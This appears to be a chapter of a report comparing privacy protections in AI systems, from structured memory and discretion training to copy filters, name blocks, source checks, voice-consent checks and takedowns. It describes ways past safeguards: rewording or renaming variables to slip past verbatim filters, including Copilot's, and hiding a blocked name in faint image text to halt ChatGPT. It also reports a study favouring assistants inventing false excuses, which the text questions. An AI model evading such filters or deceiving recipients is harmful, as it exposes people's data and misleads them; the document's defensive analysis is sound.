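Many assistants give the model its memories as one plain list, so Joanne's pregnancy appears between her starting time and her liking for short e-mails. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tests the simple change of grouping the entries under headings such as health, employment and housing. A language model sorts the entries. The entries themselves stay the same, and so does the model that writes the answers.

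The researchers tried this on seven models with PersistBench, a test that includes 200 requests that the model should answer without using memories from other parts of the user's life and 100 that require a particular memory.

| What the model receives | Answers that used an out-of-place memory | Answers that failed to use a helpful one |
|---|---|---|
| A plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed headings | about 50% | 24.4% |
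| Headings the sorter could add to | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Only the entries most similar to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings helped on both counts, but nearly half the answers still leaked. Retrieving only similar entries stopped far more leaks, mostly because the model no longer received the memories that users wanted it to use. Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off. With the SimpleMem memory system, giving the model at most five entries instead of the whole store reduced how often it stated the hidden connection from 17.7 to 9.4 per cent of cases, but also reduced the share of tasks it completed from 20.1 to 14.2 per cent.

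Headings work best when each memory clearly belongs to one part of life. Joanne's pregnancy belongs under health, but it is also why she wants the late shift. PersistBench also gives the model only about 16 memories at a time, far fewer than an assistant may collect in a year.

### Training a model to consider the recipient

Developers can also train a model to work out, before it writes, what a recipient should learn. Guangchen Lan and colleagues did this in 2025 with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. An answer gained points for details the task needed and lost points for details the model should have withheld. Without the points for needed details, the model could have earned a perfect score by leaving everything out.

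Lan and colleagues trained models on only about 700 invented examples. The models then disclosed much less information that didn't fit the context and still did their tasks well, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which the models had not been trained on. But somebody still has to decide which details are appropriate, so the doubts about who set the norms in CIMemories apply here too. Later fine-tuning may also undo the training. Goel and colleagues made models far more likely to disclose private information inappropriately by fine-tuning them on harmless conversations, so a company that adapts a model trained this way needs to test it again.

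### Leaving a secret out, blurring it or replacing it

An assistant that has correctly decided not to mention the pregnancy must still write something to Joanne's manager. It could ask for the late shift without giving a reason, give a vaguer reason such as "for health reasons", or make up a different one, such as having to drive her sister to work.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, compared these strategies in 792 scenarios. Seven models wrote replies on a user's behalf, and another model played the recipient and asked two ordinary follow-up questions, without trying to catch anybody out. A further model then read the exchange and guessed the secret. An exact guess counted as a leakage of 1, a guess in the right category as 0.5 and a wrong guess as 0. Other ratings measured whether the reply achieved the user's goal and satisfied the recipient, and the researchers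 combined the results:

overall score = (1 − leakage) × usefulness

Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Strategy | Leakage | Usefulness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Leave the secret out | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Give a vaguer reason | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Give a false but plausible reason | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Giving a vaguer reason did worst overall, even though privacy researchers often recommend it. It leaked less than using no protection, but it made the replies much less useful. Exact guesses also became 11.8 percentage points more common after follow-up questions, compared with 3.9 points for a false reason. A manager who reads "for health reasons" will naturally ask whether everything is all right, and the models tended to reply with something closer to the truth.

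Xiao and colleagues favour giving a false reason, which kept 98.5 per cent of the usefulness of an unprotected reply, while leaving the secret out kept 86.6 per cent. But leaving it out leaked least, even after the follow-ups. The case for a false reason therefore depends on usefulness, and the usefulness score includes no penalty for lying. If Joanne's manager meets her sister and asks about the lifts to work, Joanne will have to explain the excuse. Unless she had approved it, the assistant would also have misrepresented her by putting it in her letter.

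Leaving the pregnancy out seems the better default for a letter to an employer, since Joanne can then decide how to answer any questions. The choice of strategy also mattered less than it appears from the averages. It explained only 1 per cent of the variation in overall scores, while differences between scenarios explained 98.4 per cent, because in most scenarios the assistant's actions did not affect whether the secret came out.

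### Filters for copied text

If a model has memorized Joanne's forum post, a filter can compare the model's output with a stored list of known text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a filter called MemFree, which uses a list of ten-token sequences from the training data while the model is generating text. Whenever the model's next token would complete one of these sequences, MemFree blocks that token and the model picks another.

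To keep the list small, MemFree stores it in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each run on the list, the program uses a formula to choose several positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up a new run, it applies the same formula and checks whether the bits at those positions are all 1. The check never misses a listed run, but occasionally an unrelated run matches by chance and the program blocks harmless text. For an 800-gigabyte collection, a list of every ten-token run took up 40.5 gigabytes, while a list of repeated runs took 1.6.

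The researchers tested a list of runs that occurred at least ten times. The list would contain nothing from Joanne's post if the post existed on only one page.

MemFree blocked every run of tokens on its list without harming the model's performance on other tasks. But a model can still copy nine tokens, change the tenth and copy nine more. Joanne's joke might come out as "At least they validated my ticket. Five stars." In the tests, filtered models got past the filter in much the same way, by misspelling words, adjusting punctuation or replacing "and" with "&". When close copies were included, using a rough measure of similarity, the number of memorized passages was up to twice as high as for exact copies alone.

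Ippolito and colleagues also bypassed a filter in a commercial product, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. The filter blocked a famous function from the video game Quake, but when the researchers gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote out the function with French names. A French programmer could bypass the filter in the same way by accident. These models are old, but the weakness is in what the filter counts as a match, and newer models are better at rewording.

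The risk that a model will output a close copy of a passage is hard to measure because each passage has so many possible close copies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with up to two tokens changed. The risk is the sum of all their probabilities, and estimating it by sampling can take 100,000 attempts per passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method. At each token, a program keeps only the 20 or so most likely continuations. It then adds up the probabilities of those that end close enough to the original. The true risk is at least this sum, which takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts.

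A check for exact text can miss close copies. When Cooper and colleagues included close copies, the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 could reproduce rose from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent, so a check for exact text would have missed nearly half of them. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3 per cent chance of producing the exact text. Two near-copies had chances of 14.8 and 6.7 per cent, so the chance of an exact or close copy was at least 35.8 per cent. Some passages had no chance of appearing exactly but more than an 85 per cent chance of appearing almost exactly.

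A company can instead check the finished answer and have a model reword anything copied. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, BloomScrub, designed to protect publishers. It finds matches of at least 25 characters, joins overlapping ones into longer quotations and asks a model to rewrite them. It repeats this for several rounds and can refuse to answer if a quotation over the length limit remains. In tests on one set of news articles, the longest overlap with the original fell from 542 characters to 54, compared with 73 for MemFree, and the answers were almost as informative as before.

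An operator can add text to such a filter at any time, so the filter could protect Joanne's post from the day she complained instead of waiting for the next model. Short passages still get through. Zhang and colleagues counted a quotation as a failure only if it was longer than 50 or 100 characters, depending on the test, and Joanne's joke has 47. Rewording can also ruin the joke, for example by turning it into "The hospital validates parking".

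A filter cannot catch text that is missing from its list. If a chatbot fetches a new post by saltmarsh9 from the live web, the model can copy it from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in that data, and it repeated both sets equally well.

### Blocking a name

In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he went to prison for bribery. Hood was a whistleblower who had exposed corporate misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that ChatGPT then stopped with an error message whenever his name came up. By December 2024 users had found four more names with the same effect, including those of the law professors Jonathan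 Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. The model had not changed, and businesses that used it through OpenAI's programming interface could still get answers about these people.

Blocking a name stops a false story from reaching ChatGPT's users, but it also keeps the true one from them, so someone who asked about Hood would not have learned that he was a whistleblower. The block also affects everyone with the same name. ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer for a time, which OpenAI called a glitch, and Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Strangers could also exploit the block. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed this by hiding the name in faint type in a picture of an equation, which made ChatGPT stop without the user being able to see why.

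OpenAI now also considers requests to keep particular information out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that staff weigh each request individually. Joanne would have a good case because she is a private individual and the information concerns her health. But she would have to send proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to the chats in which the information appeared, and a landlord who read something false about her is unlikely to send her a link to his chat. OpenAI also says it can't independently investigate disputed facts.

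It is less clear whether invented stories count as personal data under the GDPR. Jansen says in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the stories appear factual or fictional. That would favour Arve Holmen, because ChatGPT presented the invented murders as fact.

Instead of blocking individual names, a developer can train a model to decline questions about people it has little information about. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of an open model tried to make it invent a lawsuit against real private people. The model refused in the vast majority of cases. Its other answers carried a disclaimer or were too vague to connect with a real person, although the results varied a lot with the language and the name. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) warns that training a model to avoid talking about specific people would seriously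 limit its usefulness, since many questions about people are reasonable.

### Checking an answer against its sources

A company whose chatbot answers questions about people can check each answer before showing it. Quotations are the easiest part to check, because a program can search the cited page for the exact words and remove any quotation it can't find. This would have caught the sentences that Ars Technica wrongly attributed to Scott Shambaugh, if the program had treated a page it couldn't open as a failed check.

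Summaries are harder to check. A typical system splits the summary into separate claims, finds the passage that should support each one, and has a model judge whether it does. For example, a summary might falsely claim that Joanne served a two-month suspension, based on the sentence "She served a two-month suspension in 2019". A model that receives only this sentence may well approve the claim, because identifying "she" as Denise Howell requires the whole article.

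Links in AI search are still poor evidence that anyone did this checking properly, since Oumi found that they often failed to support even correct answers. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* adds that a model may summarize the linked pages wrongly or add information from its training that isn't on them.

Even a good checker would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are false, and that a checker catches 90 per cent of the false ones but also flags 5 per cent of the true ones. It would catch 180 false claims and miss 20, but it would also flag 490 true ones. About three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong, which would tempt the company to make it less strict. (These rates are invented, but any checker that examines mostly true claims has this problem.)

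The Munich court thought it reasonable to expect Google to compare its answers with the linked pages. But the most faithful answer is sometimes the most harmful to a private person. For example, quoting Joanne's forum post exactly and linking to it would lead every reader to saltmarsh9.

### Consent checks and marks for generated voices

Somebody who clones Joanne's voice supplies both the recording and the script, so the cloning service is the first company that could stop them. It can ask the user to read aloud a sentence it has just chosen, check the words, and then compare the voice embedding of the reading with that of the uploaded recording. A man who uploaded Joanne's swimming video would fail the check because his voice doesn't match hers.

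Asking users to tick a box saying they have permission doesn't stop anyone willing to lie. A live check, which requires the user to read a sentence aloud, can also be beaten. A thief can clone the victim's voice with another program and use the clone to read the sentence, or avoid the check by running a generator on his own computer. The check also excludes some people with every right to a clone, such as a man who has lost his speech to illness and wants to recreate his voice from family videos.

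The sentence could also name the purpose. Paul Lehrman learned from a podcast that Lovo was selling a synthetic copy of his voice. If Lovo had needed a recording of him agreeing to the sale, it would have had to ask him first.

A generator can also mark its output. It can attach a signed record of how the file was made, as in the Content Credentials standard, or add a watermark, a faint pattern in the sound or picture that software can detect. The record is lost when someone films the screen or a platform strips it out. A watermark is harder to remove, but a determined person may manage it, and a generator running on that person's own computer doesn't have to add one. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a form that software can read.

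These marks show that software made a recording, but not whether the person agreed to it. If a colleague faked a recording of Joanne insulting the drivers, proof that it was generated might be all she needed. But the supplement advertisement would still use her voice to sell the product, even with an "AI-generated" label. A mark on the video of the invented swimmer would show that the woman isn't real, but not that the words are Joanne's. Once people expect marks, they may also mistake an unmarked fake for a genuine recording.

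### Finding and removing copies

Some platforms will search new uploads for a person's face if that person asks. YouTube began offering this to some of its paid creators in 2025 and required a government ID and a video selfie, so people who want protection from fakes must first give the platform a biometric record of themselves. Rare errors also add up. If a platform compared a million uploads a day with Joanne's voice and wrongly matched one in 10,000, she would have 100 false alarms to review every day.

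The platform rejected every report Paige Davis's followers made about the face-swapped video. According to Tom's Guide, the video disappeared some days later, then came back after 48 hours. It finally came down when Davis filed an intellectual property claim, using a form that took 20 minutes and required her government ID, timestamps from the videos and formal legal language.

It is reasonable for a platform not to decide removals by the number of reports, since a crowd could then remove anybody's video. A claim from an identified owner gives the platform something to check. Under US copyright law, a platform can also lose its protection from liability if it ignores a valid notice, so it has a strong reason to act. Still, this left all the work to the victim, because the platform had already received thousands of reports about the video without asking Davis whether the footage was hers.

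Tom's Guide calls the process "practically insurmountable" for people without a large following or legal knowledge. The form itself doesn't seem very difficult, and Joanne could fill it in if she knew that it existed and that the ordinary report button was useless. Her bigger problem would be finding the video, because she has no followers to tell her about it.

The claim that worked for Davis would also fail against a clone, because an advertisement in Joanne's cloned voice doesn't have to contain any part of her recording. The Take It Down Act, a US federal law passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images, including generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't cover a supplement advertisement. Joanne would have to rely on the platform's own rules against impersonation.

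### Training and output protections compared

The table lists training a model to be discreet as an output protection because it changes what the model reveals, not what it has learned about Joanne.

| What happens to Joanne | Protections applied at training | Protections applied at output |
|---|---|---|
| A model recites her forum post | Prevented if every copy stays out of the data, otherwise reduced | Long exact copies prevented if the post is on the filter's list, close copies reduced |
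| A model retells her story in other words | Reduced | Mostly untouched |
| An answer joins her details to false ones | Mostly untouched | Reduced by source checks, hidden by a name block |
| Somebody links saltmarsh9 to her name | Untouched | Slightly reduced by refusals |
| An assistant reveals her pregnancy | Untouched | Reduced |
| An invented woman recites her video | Untouched | Reduced by takedown, if she finds it |
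| An advertisement uses her cloned voice | Untouched | Reduced by consent checks and takedown |
| A chatbot claims to have lost a pregnancy too | Mostly untouched | Reduced if developers train it not to claim experience |

People disagree about several of these entries. The guarantee in differential privacy usually covers a stretch of text rather than everything one person wrote, though a supporter might say that it prevents recitation. Unlearning is also disputed, because researchers have repeatedly recovered information it was supposed to remove from a model.

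Whether a name block is an adequate remedy depends on what one expects a remedy to do. If a landlord asks an AI system about a tenant and gets no answer, the block has worked. That isn't enough for noyb, which objects to companies hiding false information instead of correcting it.

The protection against re-identification is the weakest of those applied at output. It arguably doesn't count as protection, because people trying to identify someone can get around a model's refusals. The clues are in the posts, so Joanne could protect herself better by editing her old posts than by relying on a model to refuse, provided nobody has already copied them.
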